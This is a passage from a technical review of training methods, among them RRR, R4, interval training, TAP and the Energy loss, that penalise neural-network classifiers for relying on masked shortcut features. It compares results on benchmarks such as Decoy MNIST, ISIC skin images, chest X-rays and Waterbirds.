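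In the two-neuron model, one neuron that passes on the shortcut can have squared weights that sum to 2, not counting the constants inside the neurons. The version with flat ends needs a sum of at least 8, and any other function with flat ends needs more than 4. Weight decay therefore penalizes a model more for hiding the shortcut behind flat ends than for passing it on directly, where the explanation penalty can act on it.

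### What smoothness costs

Heo and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane, with the vertical coordinate as the shortcut. The correct boundary was a pair of vertical lines. With RRR and no weight decay, the boundary was almost vertical at every training point but curved overall. Strong weight decay straightened it.

Strong weight decay is a crude remedy, because it also makes the network less sensitive to the features it should use. In the Gaussian process, one could choose a long length scale for the shortcut alone, but an ordinary neural network has no separate setting for each feature.

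Heo and colleagues measured this side effect on their own, harder version of Decoy MNIST. Each image shows a digit in one randomly chosen half and, in the other, a decoy whose colour reveals the label. RRR made the network insensitive to both the decoy and the digit. The typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but that was still 26% of the gradient on the digit.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* reports a similar result on the ISIC skin images. It computed how much the gradients could vary when the masked pixels changed slightly. For an ordinary network, the figures were 0.42 on the masked pixels and 0.45 on the rest. For the RRR network, they were 0.0017 and 0.002.

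The same paper suggests that weight decay may have caused much of the improvement in earlier experiments. On Decoy MNIST, RRR's worst-group accuracy fell quickly when weight decay moved away from its best value, but hardly changed with the number of masks. If the masks had caused most of the improvement, using fewer should have lowered accuracy more.

### Altering the masked features

Heo and colleagues propose training the network to give the right answer even when the masked features change. For an example with input $x$, label $y$ and mask $m$, the loss is

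$$\ell(f(x), y) + \rho \max_{|\epsilon_d| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + m\odot\epsilon),\, y\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two lists, so only masked features change. The limit $\kappa$ sets how far each can move, and $\rho$ sets the weight of the second term.

In the opening example, the model has to give up the shortcut only if $\kappa$ is large enough. If $\kappa$ is 0.25, an example with $x = 0$ can move only to 0.25, where the model still gives the right class a probability of 94%. The extra loss is small, so the model can keep the shortcut. If $\kappa$ is 1, the example can move all the way to $x = 1$, where the model gives the right class a probability of only 2%. Training now includes what amounts to a conflict example, and the model must use another feature to keep its loss low.

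Finding the worst change exactly is rarely possible, so Heo and colleagues tried three substitutes:

- *Sampled training* adds random noise to the masked features and averages the loss over several noisy copies.
- *Adversarial training* takes seven steps in the direction that raises the loss, returning to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it.
- *Interval training* computes a range that is certain to contain every output the network could give.

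Adversarial training can have the same problem as RRR. In the opening example, the slope at exactly $x = 0$ is zero, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow and needs a random starting point instead.

Interval training replaces each masked value with its lowest and highest possible values and carries both through the network, one layer at a time, so there is no starting point to choose. It then computes the cross-entropy using the lowest possible logit for the right class and the highest for every other class. If this loss is small, no allowed change to the masked values can make the network predict the wrong class.

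The calculated ranges contain every possible value, but they are too wide. In the two-neuron model, let $x$ vary from 0 to 1. The first neuron's sum lies between 0 and 0.75 and the second's between 0 and 0.25, so the calculation gives an output between −0.5 and 1.5. The true range is 0 to 1. The calculated range is wider because the calculation treats the neurons as independent, when the second is active only if the first is.

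Theorem 2 gives an upper limit on how much the shortcut can matter after training of this kind:

$$|f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2)| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the greatest distance along the shortcut from any input to a training point, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. $C$ is the greatest distance along the shortcut from any input to one where the trained model has a low loss. Better training reduces $C$, and therefore the limit, without requiring a smoother function. The theorem doesn't show that training will make $C$ small.

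### Many irrelevant features

Random noise becomes less effective as the number of irrelevant features grows. In Proposition 1, Heo and colleagues consider linear regression with $D$ irrelevant features that all equal the target $y$, and one relevant feature that equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Sampled training adds noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The weights are then

$$w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{K + D}, \qquad w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{K + D}$$

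Regression gives each noisy copy of $y$ a weight in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its noise. The relevant feature has precision $K$, and the irrelevant features have a precision of 1 each, or $D$ in total. Suppose $K = 10$:

| Irrelevant features $D$ | Weight of the relevant feature | Combined weight of the irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
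| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 392 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The last row corresponds to masking half of an MNIST image. The noise barely protects the model, because averaging 392 pixels cancels most of it out. The regression relies on that average, which is a very accurate copy of the target.

In a linear model, a worst-case change would not have this weakness. It would shift every irrelevant feature in the same direction, moving the output by $\kappa$ times their combined weight, however many there were. In a deep network, the worst-case change is hard to find, and Heo and colleagues expect the search to get less reliable with more masked features.

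### Results of altering the features

Heo and colleagues tested these methods on their half-image decoys, the leaf images and ISIC. For the leaves, they replaced the background in the test images with a uniform average colour. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over three runs. For the decoys and the leaves, each class is a group. For ISIC, the groups are malignant lesions, benign lesions with a patch and benign lesions without one.

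| Training | Half-image decoys | Leaves | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.5 ± 5.4% | 54.8 ± 1.3% | 55.9 ± 2.3% |
| RRR | 46.2 ± 1.1% | 68.2 ± 1.4% | 60.2 ± 7.4% |
| Sampled | 19.5 ± 1.4% | 64.5 ± 0.3% | 55.2 ± 6.6% |
| Adversarial | 51.4 ± 0.3% | 78.5 ± 0.3% | 64.4 ± 4.3% |
| Interval | 47.6 ± 2.0% | 73.8 ± 1.7% | 64.2 ± 1.2% |
| Adversarial with RRR | 95.8 ± 0.4% | 76.7 ± 2.8% | 67.5 ± 1.1% |
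| Interval with RRR | 95.0 ± 0.6% | 80.1 ± 0.3% | 65.2 ± 1.8% |

Sampled training did badly on the decoys, as Proposition 1 would suggest, because half of each image is irrelevant. RRR, adversarial training and interval training each recovered about half of the accuracy, and combining RRR with either adversarial or interval training recovered almost all of it.

The gradients may explain why the combinations worked. Interval training left a large gradient on the decoy (6.7, compared with 0.0023 for RRR), but this was only 5% of the gradient on the digit. Interval training had taught the network to use the digit without fully suppressing the decoy gradient, whereas RRR had suppressed both gradients.

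The gains on ISIC are smaller, and the runs vary more. RRR raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 56% to 67%, but lowered it on malignant lesions from 80% to 63%. The malignant result had a standard deviation of 11 points, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

Heo and colleagues also tested behaviour directly on ISIC. They took benign images with a patch and painted the patch an average colour. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 99% to 62%. With interval training it fell from 99% to 82%, and adding RRR made almost no difference. Even the better networks therefore still relied on the patch in some images, although the standard deviations after painting were between 10 and 17 points.

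### Penalising the steepest nearby point

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, by Mihnea Ghitu, Vihari Piratla and Matthew Wicker, keeps the idea of a gradient penalty but applies it to a region around each training example. The method's name is R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". Its loss is

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| < \varepsilon} \big\|\, m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi) \,\big\|$$

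The second term is the largest masked gradient among all inputs that differ from $x$ by less than $\varepsilon$ in the masked features.

In the opening example, this penalty is positive for any $\varepsilon$. Within 0.1 of a training value, the slope reaches 0.54, and within 0.25 it reaches 1.13. Altering a value by 0.25 barely changed the model's answers, so R4 can detect this shortcut in a much smaller neighbourhood than perturbation training can.

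The two-neuron version is flat within 0.25 of each training value, so R4 does not penalize it if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than that. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5, the neighbourhoods of 0 and 1 overlap, so R4 penalizes any steep part between them. If the masked slope is at most $\delta^*$ throughout this range, moving the shortcut from 0 to 1 changes the output by at most $\delta^*$. In Decoy MNIST, neighbouring shades of the square are about 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so the neighbourhoods can be much smaller and still overlap.

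Ghitu and colleagues prove a slightly weaker limit, $\delta^*\varepsilon(1 + \varepsilon/2)$, for the change within one neighbourhood. Their proof assumes that a small slope implies small curvature, which is false in general, because a tiny, rapid ripple can have a small slope but large curvature. The limit still holds, because an output whose slope is at most $\delta^*$ cannot change by more than $\delta^*\varepsilon$ over a distance $\varepsilon$.

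They also argue that perturbation training should do worse than R4 as the number of masked features $k$ grows. For linear regression, they derive a limit on the masked weights that grows with $\sqrt{k}$ under interval training but stays constant under R4. The $\sqrt{k}$ factor appears because the proof changes one feature at a time, and it disappears if all the masked features can change together, as interval training allows. The evidence for R4's advantage is therefore mainly experimental.

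R4's formula, unlike RRR's, does not square the gradient, and this difference could also matter. In the two-weight model of Wang, He and Cui, a penalty on the squared gradient only weakened a shortcut gradually. With the same values ($c = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.2$), a penalty on the size of the gradient would remove the shortcut entirely at a strength of 0.3.

### Three ways to approximate R4

Finding the largest masked gradient exactly is also too hard for a realistic network. Sampled R4 tries a fixed number of random alterations and keeps the largest gradient it finds, while Adversarial R4 searches for the largest gradient step by step. Either method may miss the largest gradient and so underestimate the penalty.

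Certified R4 instead computes a value that the true maximum cannot exceed. It uses the interval arithmetic method from *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022), which carries lower and upper bounds forward through the network, as interval training does, and then backwards through the gradient calculation. A ReLU neuron that stays inactive throughout the input range has a slope of 0, one that stays active has a slope of 1, and one that might switch is given the interval from 0 to 1. For the two-neuron model with $x$ between 0 and 0.5, only the first neuron can switch, so the gradient lies between 0 and 2.

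Wicker and colleagues applied these ranges to every feature to stop small changes to an image from changing its explanation. On a simple dataset with two crescent-shaped classes, the boundary between the classes became a straight line as they enlarged the neighbourhood. On MNIST, accuracy fell by about two points for every 0.01 added to the neighbourhood's radius. R4 varies and penalises only the masked features, which leaves the network freer to use the others in complicated ways.

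The printed formulas for the approximations do not quite match R4's loss, because they measure the largest change in the gradient within the neighbourhood instead of the largest gradient. A model that outputs $x$ has a slope of 1 everywhere, so the change is zero even though the model relies completely on the shortcut. The code may well have penalised the gradient itself, since otherwise R4's strong results on Decoy MNIST would be hard to explain.

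### Results with R4

Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on the original Decoy MNIST, with its small grey squares, and on four other datasets, using the same kind of measurement. Decoy DERM adds a coloured patch to the corner of skin images. In Decoy IMDB, a set of film reviews, every positive training review begins with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". Each test review contains one of the two words, chosen at random, at a random place. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the standard deviation across runs.

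| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Leaves | Decoy IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22.4 ± 1.7% | 48.4 ± 0.0% | 51.7 ± 3.1% | 52.5 ± 10.0% | 0.1 ± 0.0% |
| RRR | 85.4 ± 5.9% | 68.3 ± 8.8% | 63.0 ± 4.1% | 64.8 ± 20.6% | 64.7 ± 19.7% |
| Interval with RRR | 88.1 ± 1.9% | 70.1 ± 5.6% | 70.9 ± 2.1% | 76.0 ± 5.1% | – |
| Sampled R4 | 88.9 ± 1.4% | 69.5 ± 0.4% | 78.2 ± 4.5% | 66.5 ± 29.2% | 74.0 ± 5.4% |
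| Adversarial R4 | 89.5 ± 1.2% | 70.5 ± 1.3% | 66.7 ± 1.9% | 79.2 ± 5.7% | 83.0 ± 12.3% |
| Certified R4 | 94.7 ± 0.4% | 78.1 ± 4.9% | 71.5 ± 9.2% | 82.3 ± 1.1% | – |

On Decoy MNIST, certified R4 had the highest average accuracy, at 97.0%, compared with 92.2% for RRR and 63.9% without a penalty. However, Ross and colleagues' own RRR network had reached 96%, so different settings for the RRR baseline might have narrowed the gap.

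Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of each image, a common way to get steadier explanations, did not help RRR here. Worst-group accuracy was 85.3% with averaging and 85.4% without it.

No version of R4 was best on every dataset. On ISIC, the sampled version had the highest worst-group accuracy, and the certified version did about as well as interval training plus RRR. On the leaves, the sampled version varied so much between runs that its average means little, while the certified version was accurate and consistent. The certified version beat interval training plus RRR by 6 points in this comparison, but its lead would be only 2 points against the 80.1% that Heo and colleagues had reported for the same combination.

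The unpenalised network averaged 50% accuracy on Decoy IMDB, with worst-group accuracy close to zero. A network that followed only the planted word would get these scores if each group was defined by both the word and the review's sentiment. R4 raised worst-group accuracy considerably, but the exact gain is uncertain because RRR's results had a spread of nearly 20 points.

For Salient ImageNet, a set of ordinary photographs with masks for irrelevant regions, Ghitu and colleagues used a different measure, *relative core sensitivity*. It compares accuracy when noise covers the irrelevant region, $a_C$, with accuracy when noise covers the relevant one, $a_S$. If $\bar{a}$ is the average of the two, the score is

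$$100 \times \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

A score of 0 means that noise in either region does equal harm, and 100 is the best possible.

| Training on Salient ImageNet | Accuracy | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.1% | 48.5 |
| RRR | 95.5% | 51.6 |
| Sampled R4 | 98.2% | 62.4 |
| Adversarial R4 | 99.1% | 68.5 |

Adversarial R4 had the best score, with no loss of accuracy. The paper gives no spreads for these results. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 112 images, in which RRR made five mistakes and the unpenalised network made one, so they are weak evidence of how much each penalty lowers accuracy. Heo and colleagues had found a larger drop in accuracy with RRR on the same kind of task, from 96.4% to 88.3%.

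### Missing and faulty masks

Ghitu and colleagues also varied the share of training images with masks. On Decoy MNIST, certified R4 kept its accuracy until no masks were left. RRR and interval training got worse quickly as that share fell, and the other two versions of R4 did better than both.

The comparison favours certified R4 because Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks. Certified R4 used no weight decay on this dataset, so it lost only masks, while the other methods lost both. In earlier runs with constant weight decay, the accuracy of the methods that used it barely changed with the number of masks. RRR's rapid decline may therefore be due more to the loss of weight decay than to the loss of masks.

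In another test, the whole training set shrank but the proportion of masked images stayed the same. Certified R4's worst-group accuracy fell by less than 10 points on both Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM.

Faulty masks did more harm than missing ones. Ghitu and colleagues corrupted the masks for R4 in four ways:

| Fault | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mask too small | Very little |
| Mask in the wrong place | Lower, especially with large masks |
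| Mask shifted slightly | Lower, especially with large masks |
| Mask too large | Lowest |

A mask that is too large suppresses part of the intended rule along with the shortcut. A mask that is too small still covers part of the shortcut, which fits Friedrich and colleagues' results with half masks on Decoy MNIST. When it is unclear where a shortcut ends, marking too little of it is probably better than marking too much.

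*From Attribution to Action*, by Hong, Chen and colleagues, makes a similar point about masks that mark the region a network *should* use. They prove that leaving some relevant features out of the mask can never lower the best achievable error on familiar data, and raises it if those features carry information that the remaining ones lack. A mask that includes some of the background leaves the model more sensitive to background changes.

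Hong and colleagues tested masks from Segment Anything, a general-purpose program that outlines objects in photographs. In one case it outlined the surroundings and missed the dogs. They blurred everything outside the masks and ran several trained classifiers on the blurred images. All of the classifiers were less accurate than when the masks came from a network trained for the task. This shows that the Segment Anything masks removed useful parts of the images or kept misleading ones. It is only indirect evidence about training with such masks, because the classifiers were already trained.

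### Costs and limits on size

Heo and colleagues measured training time on ISIC relative to ordinary training:

| Method | Training time |
|---|---|
| Interval | 2.2 times |
| RRR | 2.3 times |
| Interval with RRR | 3.5 times |
| Adversarial | 4.9 times |
| Adversarial with RRR | 7.0 times |

Sampled R4 needs a forward and a backward pass for every random alteration of every image, so ten alterations require ten times as many gradient calculations as RRR, though these can run in parallel. Wicker and colleagues estimate that the interval calculation behind certified R4 takes about as much computation as four forward passes.

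Interval methods are limited mainly by the size of the network. In the two-neuron model, the computed range was twice as wide as the true one. If every layer doubled the error, the range would be about a thousand times too wide after ten layers, and a penalty based on it would have little to do with the network's behaviour. Heo and colleagues recommend interval training only for networks with fewer than four layers. Ghitu and colleagues used the sampled and adversarial versions of R4 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and the language model BERT, but report no certified results for either.

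Certified R4 was also sensitive to the design of small networks. When Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers without retuning it, its accuracy dropped quickly on both Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM. The sampled and adversarial versions were less affected, and with three layers their worst-group accuracy was up to 40 points higher than RRR's. The certified range of the masked gradients stayed close to zero in all these networks, even the ones that had become inaccurate. A network can therefore be almost unaffected by small changes to the masked features and still fail to learn the rule the mask was meant to leave available.

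## Does the method work on natural images and text?

RRR and R4 both need a mask that separates the shortcut from the features a model should use. In natural images, the two may occupy the same pixels. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that responds to a yellow square. The model may be responding to the colour, the shape or both, and a mask over the square can't separate colour from shape.

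Suppose that a dataset contains red and green digits. Each pixel has a red value $r$ and a green value $g$. The sum $b = r + g$ is the brightness, which traces the digit's shape, and the difference $c = r - g$ indicates the colour. If $f$ is the network's output, masking the pixel penalises

$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial r}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial g}\right)^2 = 2\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial b}\right)^2 + 2\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right)^2$$

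This penalty discourages the use of shape as much as the use of colour. Penalising $(\partial f/\partial r - \partial f/\partial g)^2$ instead would target colour alone, because it equals $4(\partial f/\partial c)^2$.

Most properties of an image, such as texture or posture, affect different pixels in every photograph, so no fixed combination of pixel values represents them. One alternative is to apply the penalty inside the network. For example, concept-based models first compute scores for learned concepts, such as "wheel" or "leaf", and then choose a class using a weighted sum of those scores. A person can mark a concept as irrelevant, and training can penalise its weight.

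However, the model may learn the same concept again elsewhere. Bontempelli and colleagues describe a class in which every training image contains a yellow square, along with a green circle in half the images and a pink triangle in the other half. A model with two concepts for this class can classify the training images perfectly using only the square. If a penalty stops it from using the square as concept 1, it can learn the square as concept 2. Bontempelli and colleagues therefore propose a loss meant to remain valid when the concepts change during training.

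### Penalising internal activity

Zhang, Williams and Toni, in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (2023), penalise the activity of a convolutional network's neurons. Their method still uses a mask on the image, so it can't separate colour from shape. They note that RRR and RBR had succeeded on datasets that need only relatively shallow networks, such as VGG-16, and argue that a shortcut can re-emerge in the later layers of deeper networks.

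Their *targeted activation penalty*, or TAP, relies on the fact that a convolutional layer keeps the layout of the image. Activity in the top-left corner of a layer comes mainly from the top-left corner of the picture. For each chosen layer $l$, TAP adds up the outputs of all the filters at each position to get a map $A^l$. It then enlarges the mask by one pixel on each side and shrinks it to the size of the map, giving $M^l$. The penalty is

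$$\frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i,j} M^l_{ij}A^l_{ij}$$

where $L$ is the number of penalised layers. A forward pass already computes the maps, so TAP doesn't need to differentiate a gradient.

Zhang and colleagues prove a connection to RRR. When a ReLU neuron's output is pushed to zero, its slope is normally zero too, so small changes to the image no longer pass through it. If this happens at every position that a masked pixel can affect, the layer's gradient with respect to that pixel is zero.

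TAP also makes it harder for a model to use the kind of rule that RRR misses, whose output is flat at each training value but changes between them. If the neurons' outputs are zero for both values of a shortcut, the later layers receive the same signal for both and can't distinguish them.

In practice, the penalty can miss some of the signal. With 3 by 3 filters and no pooling, one pixel affects an area $2l + 1$ positions wide in layer $l$, or 21 positions in layer 10. The slightly enlarged mask covers much less than this area. Zhang and colleagues kept it small because penalising a larger area could suppress useful features.

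The TAP paper tests the method on chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, and on knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis. One experiment added a vertical stripe near the edge of each image, whose brightness indicated the label. In the test images, the stripe's brightness was swapped between the two classes on the chest X-rays and randomised on the knee X-rays. The chest results are F-scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The knee results are average errors, measured in grades, where lower is better. DenseNet-121 is the deepest of the three networks.

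| Training | Chest, VGG-16 | Chest, ResNet-18 | Chest, DenseNet-121 | Knee, VGG-16 | Knee, ResNet-18 | Knee, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images without stripes | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.505 | 0.630 | 0.623 |
| No penalty | 0.719 | 0.529 | 0.054 | 1.475 | 1.484 | 1.515 |
| RRR | 0.927 | 0.536 | 0.523 | 1.068 | 1.188 | 1.360 |
| RBR | 0.688 | 0.469 | 0.013 | 1.364 | 1.392 | 1.424 |
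| TAP | 0.907 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.687 | 0.700 | 0.845 |

TAP almost completely restored performance on the chest images. On the knee images, it did much better than RRR and RBR but not as well as training without stripes. DenseNet-121 with TAP still relied partly on the stripe, since its error was 0.53 when the stripes kept their original meaning and 0.85 when they were random.

RRR's results on the chest images fit the criticism about depth, because the method worked with VGG-16 but not with the deeper networks. But depth can't be the only cause, since RRR also did badly with VGG-16 on the knee images. On MNIST with grey squares, where Zhang and colleagues used a network with only two convolutional layers, RRR did slightly better than TAP, with 98.7% accuracy against 97.9% when the squares were random.

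RRR may also have failed on DenseNet-121 because the penalty was too weak. In another experiment, where the shortcut was a text tag in a corner of each chest X-ray, Zhang and colleagues chose an RRR strength of 10⁻⁷ for DenseNet-121. Its F-score with swapped tags was 0.429, compared with 0.426 without a penalty. They chose the strengths using validation images with altered tags, so a stronger penalty presumably did worse on those images.

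The paper's RRR formula also differs from Ross and colleagues' version. It differentiates the sum of the network's outputs instead of the sum of the log probabilities. If the outputs are probabilities, they add up to 1, so the penalty is always zero. If they are logits, a shortcut that raises one class's logit and lowers another's by the same amount adds nothing to the penalty. RRR worked well on MNIST, so the code probably used the correct sum.

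On the tagged knee images, the explanation changed more than the model did. Zhang and colleagues ranked positions by input gradient or by activity in the deepest penalised layer, then measured how much of the tag fell within the top quarter. A random ranking would place 25% of the tag there.

| VGG-16 on tagged knee images | Input gradient | Deepest penalised layer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on images without tags | 1% | 2% |
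| No penalty | 66% | 100% |
| RRR | 2% | 100% |
| TAP | 7% | 6% |

With RRR, the tag almost disappeared from the largest input gradients, but it still produced strong activity deep in the network. Strong activity alone doesn't prove that a network uses a feature, since even the network trained without tags responded strongly to them in its earlier layers. But Zhang and colleagues found that the RRR networks' knee predictions got considerably worse when the tags changed, so the networks were still using them.

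TAP also needs much less compute than RRR or RBR. On VGG-16, it ran at 11.8 training steps per second, compared with 12.1 for ordinary training, 2.6 for RRR and 1.7 for RBR. TAP used 4.4 GB of memory, the same as ordinary training, while RRR used 9.7 GB. On DenseNet-121, RBR ran out of memory with batches of 16 images.

Drawing masks by hand on medical images is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also tried generating them. They trained a "teacher" network on a small set of images without tags, then masked the parts of each tagged image where the teacher's input gradient was small. For the chest X-rays, a teacher trained on a set 1% as large as the tagged dataset was enough. Its F-score was only 0.668, but the networks trained with its masks scored much higher and relied little on the tags. With random masks, two of the three networks still relied on the tags.

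The generated masks worked less well on the knee images. VGG-16 kept using the tags, and ResNet-18 did not learn the task well. Masking a larger area did not make up for inaccurate masks.

### Everyday photographs

Shortcuts in everyday photographs are less obvious than tags added to medical images, where the shortcut's exact location is known. For example, a network may treat a person as evidence for a bicycle because the two often appear together. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) compared ways of directing networks towards the objects themselves. They used two large photograph collections, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, in which one image can have several labels. For guidance, they used rectangles drawn around the objects (bounding boxes) rather than exact outlines.

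They compared four losses, each of which treats the importance map for one class differently:

| Loss | Inside the box | Outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Increases the share of positive importance | Reduces the share of positive importance |
| L1 | Encourages high importance everywhere | Discourages importance |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | Encourages high importance everywhere | No direct effect |
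| RRR* | No direct effect | Discourages importance |

RRR* is Rao and colleagues' variant of RRR, which works with any differentiable explanation and scales the map by its largest value. The Energy loss uses the fraction of the map's positive importance that lies in the box:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{d\in\text{box}} a_d^+}{\sum_d a_d^+}$$

Here $a_d^+$ is the importance of pixel $d$, with negative values set to zero. Training adds $-\lambda E$ to the loss, so a higher share of importance in the box lowers the loss.

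The Energy loss gave the best balance between accuracy and the share of importance inside the box. The L1 loss gave the best overlap between the important area and the whole box. Because the Energy loss doesn't require every pixel in the box to matter, networks trained with it also highlighted the object more than the background inside the box.

At the last layer, guidance improved the explanations of every type of network tested. At the input, it worked best with B-cos networks, which are designed to produce an importance map from their own calculations. The best B-cos network had 71.7% of the importance in the box and an F1 score (another name for the F-score) of 79.4%, compared with 55.8% and 69.0% for the best ordinary network. Penalising a middle layer of a B-cos network improved the input maps by a similar amount, and training was 1.7 times as fast.

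The method worked with few boxes, and with the Energy loss the boxes could also be imprecise. With boxes on only 1% of the VOC training images, or 25 photographs, the share of importance inside the box rose by up to 23 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked almost as well as boxes on all of them. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% had little effect on results with the Energy loss but made results with the L1 loss considerably worse.

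These results mainly describe explanations. Raising the share of importance in the right region doesn't necessarily reduce the background's influence, as with Dembinsky and colleagues' rescaled maps. If the total importance is 1 inside the box and 1 outside, $E$ is 50%. Increasing the importance inside to 3 raises $E$ to 75% without making the background less important. $E$ also ignores negative importance, as the wrong-reason score does.

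Accuracy on VOC and COCO can't show whether the method works either, because the test photographs have much the same context as the training ones. A network that stops using a person to recognise a bicycle loses a clue that is still useful in the test. Guidance sometimes raised F1, by up to 1.4 points in one type of network, but more often there was a trade-off between F1 and the explanation score.

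Rao and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment is a better test of behaviour. Bird and background always matched in training, as in the DivDis test. The researchers provided boxes for 1% of the training images and tested the networks on all four combinations of bird and background. The table shows accuracy with the Energy loss, and its two middle columns contain only conflict examples.

| Network and penalised layer | Land birds on water | Water birds on land | Overall |
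|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, no penalty | 37.2% | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| B-cos, input | 40.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| B-cos, last layer | 41.0% | 53.1% | 71.1% |
| Ordinary, no penalty | 39.6% | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary, input | 42.4% | 47.9% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary, last layer | 56.1% | 60.7% | 78.1% |

The B-cos network did worst on land birds on water, where its accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. Rao and colleagues instead describe water birds on land as the worst group and report an improvement from 43.4% to 56.1%. Although B-cos networks had the best input explanations on VOC, the ordinary network with a penalty at the last layer did best on both kinds of conflict example. It still got more than 40% of the land birds on water wrong, so the penalty weakened the background rule but did not replace it.

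In a reversed version of the task, the networks had to classify the background and ignore the bird. Applying the penalty at the input lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on land birds over water from 60.4% to 50.7%, but raised the B-cos network's accuracy from 62.8% to 70.2%.

### Which layer matters

TAP penalises several layers, while much of the work with Grad-CAM penalises only the last convolutional layer. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) studied where shortcuts arise in a network. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained two copies side by side, one on normal data and one on data with a shortcut. The copies shared some blocks, which learned only from the normal data. Comparing the copies' errors on normal test images showed how much the other blocks contributed to the errors the shortcut caused.

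In one dataset, the shortcut was a small handwritten digit in the corner of each photograph. No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy, and the other datasets showed similar patterns. Early blocks contributed mostly by representing the shortcut, and later blocks by losing features that the network would need if the shortcut were absent. The dataset and the type of network explained 87% of the variation in where fine-tuned networks represented the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that remedies aimed at particular layers should depend on the dataset and the type of network.

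They did not test explanation penalties, but their results suggest a reason a penalty at one layer may not be enough. Suppressing the shortcut in an early layer does not by itself restore useful features that later layers have lost. The good results with the last layer on Waterbirds may therefore not carry over to other data.

### Penalising properties instead of pixels

The method of Pal and colleagues can separate properties that share pixels, because it applies its penalty to the numbers in a compressed version of each image. A β-VAE, a network trained to reconstruct images from short lists of numbers, does the compression, and β controls how strongly training encourages the numbers to vary independently. If $v_j$ is the absolute correlation between number $j$ and the label, the method adds noise with standard deviation $\alpha v_j$ to that number. For small noise, the resulting gradient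 penalty on the number is proportional to $v_j^2$.

They tested this on red and green digits. As in Wang, He and Cui's marker experiment, the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 with a quarter of the labels wrong, so a classifier that used only shape could score about 75% at best. One of the compressed numbers had a correlation of 0.72 with the label. Changing it altered the digit's colour while mostly preserving its shape, and masks on pixels could not have separated the two.

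| Training images where colour matches the label | Ordinary training, altered colours | Pal and colleagues, altered colours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 27.3% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 70.3% |

The method worked only when the compression separated colour from shape. With a low β, accuracy fell to about 10%, as with ordinary training. Adding equal noise to every number did not help either, so the improvement depended on targeting the right numbers.

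When colour matches every label, the assumption that the shortcut has the stronger correlation holds even for the complete rules, because shape matches only 75% of the labels. When colour matches only 70%, shape predicts the label slightly better, yet the method still beat ordinary training. The assumption therefore seems to apply to each compressed number separately, not to the rule as a whole.

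Suppose, for example, that the shortcut is a single number that always equals the label, +1 or −1. The intended rule takes a majority vote among nine independent numbers, each also +1 or −1, and it too always gives the right label. But each of the nine numbers has a correlation of only 0.27 with the label, because a single vote often differs from the majority. The penalty on the shortcut is therefore about 13 times as strong as the penalty on any one vote.

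If the intended rule used the single number and the shortcut used the nine votes, the method would penalise the intended rule more. If each rule used one number, the penalties would be equal, as in the earlier linear example. So when both rules predict perfectly, the method can favour the intended rule, the shortcut or neither, depending on how the compression represents them.

The method could not reliably choose between the rules in the toy colour images. The colour of a single pixel does not correlate with the label, because both rules depend on comparing pixels. If the compression instead produced one number for "corners match" and another for "top-middle colours all differ", both would correlate perfectly with the label.

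Pal and colleagues tested the method on photographs in which both rules predicted every training label. One CelebA task was to recognise blond hair when all the blond people in the training set were women and everyone else was a man. Worst-group accuracy rose from 27.5% with ordinary training to 58.9% with the method. In another task, smiling was a shortcut for judging attractiveness, and worst-group accuracy rose from 15.3% to 61.0%. On Waterbirds, it rose only from 23.9% to 31.0%.

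The paper attributes the poor result on Waterbirds to the background, which is spread over the image and hard to compress into a few separate numbers. This resembles the case where the shortcut uses the nine votes. Starting from a pretrained network gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, but the training set for that experiment included conflict examples, so this result doesn't show how well the method works without them.

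### Removal and language models

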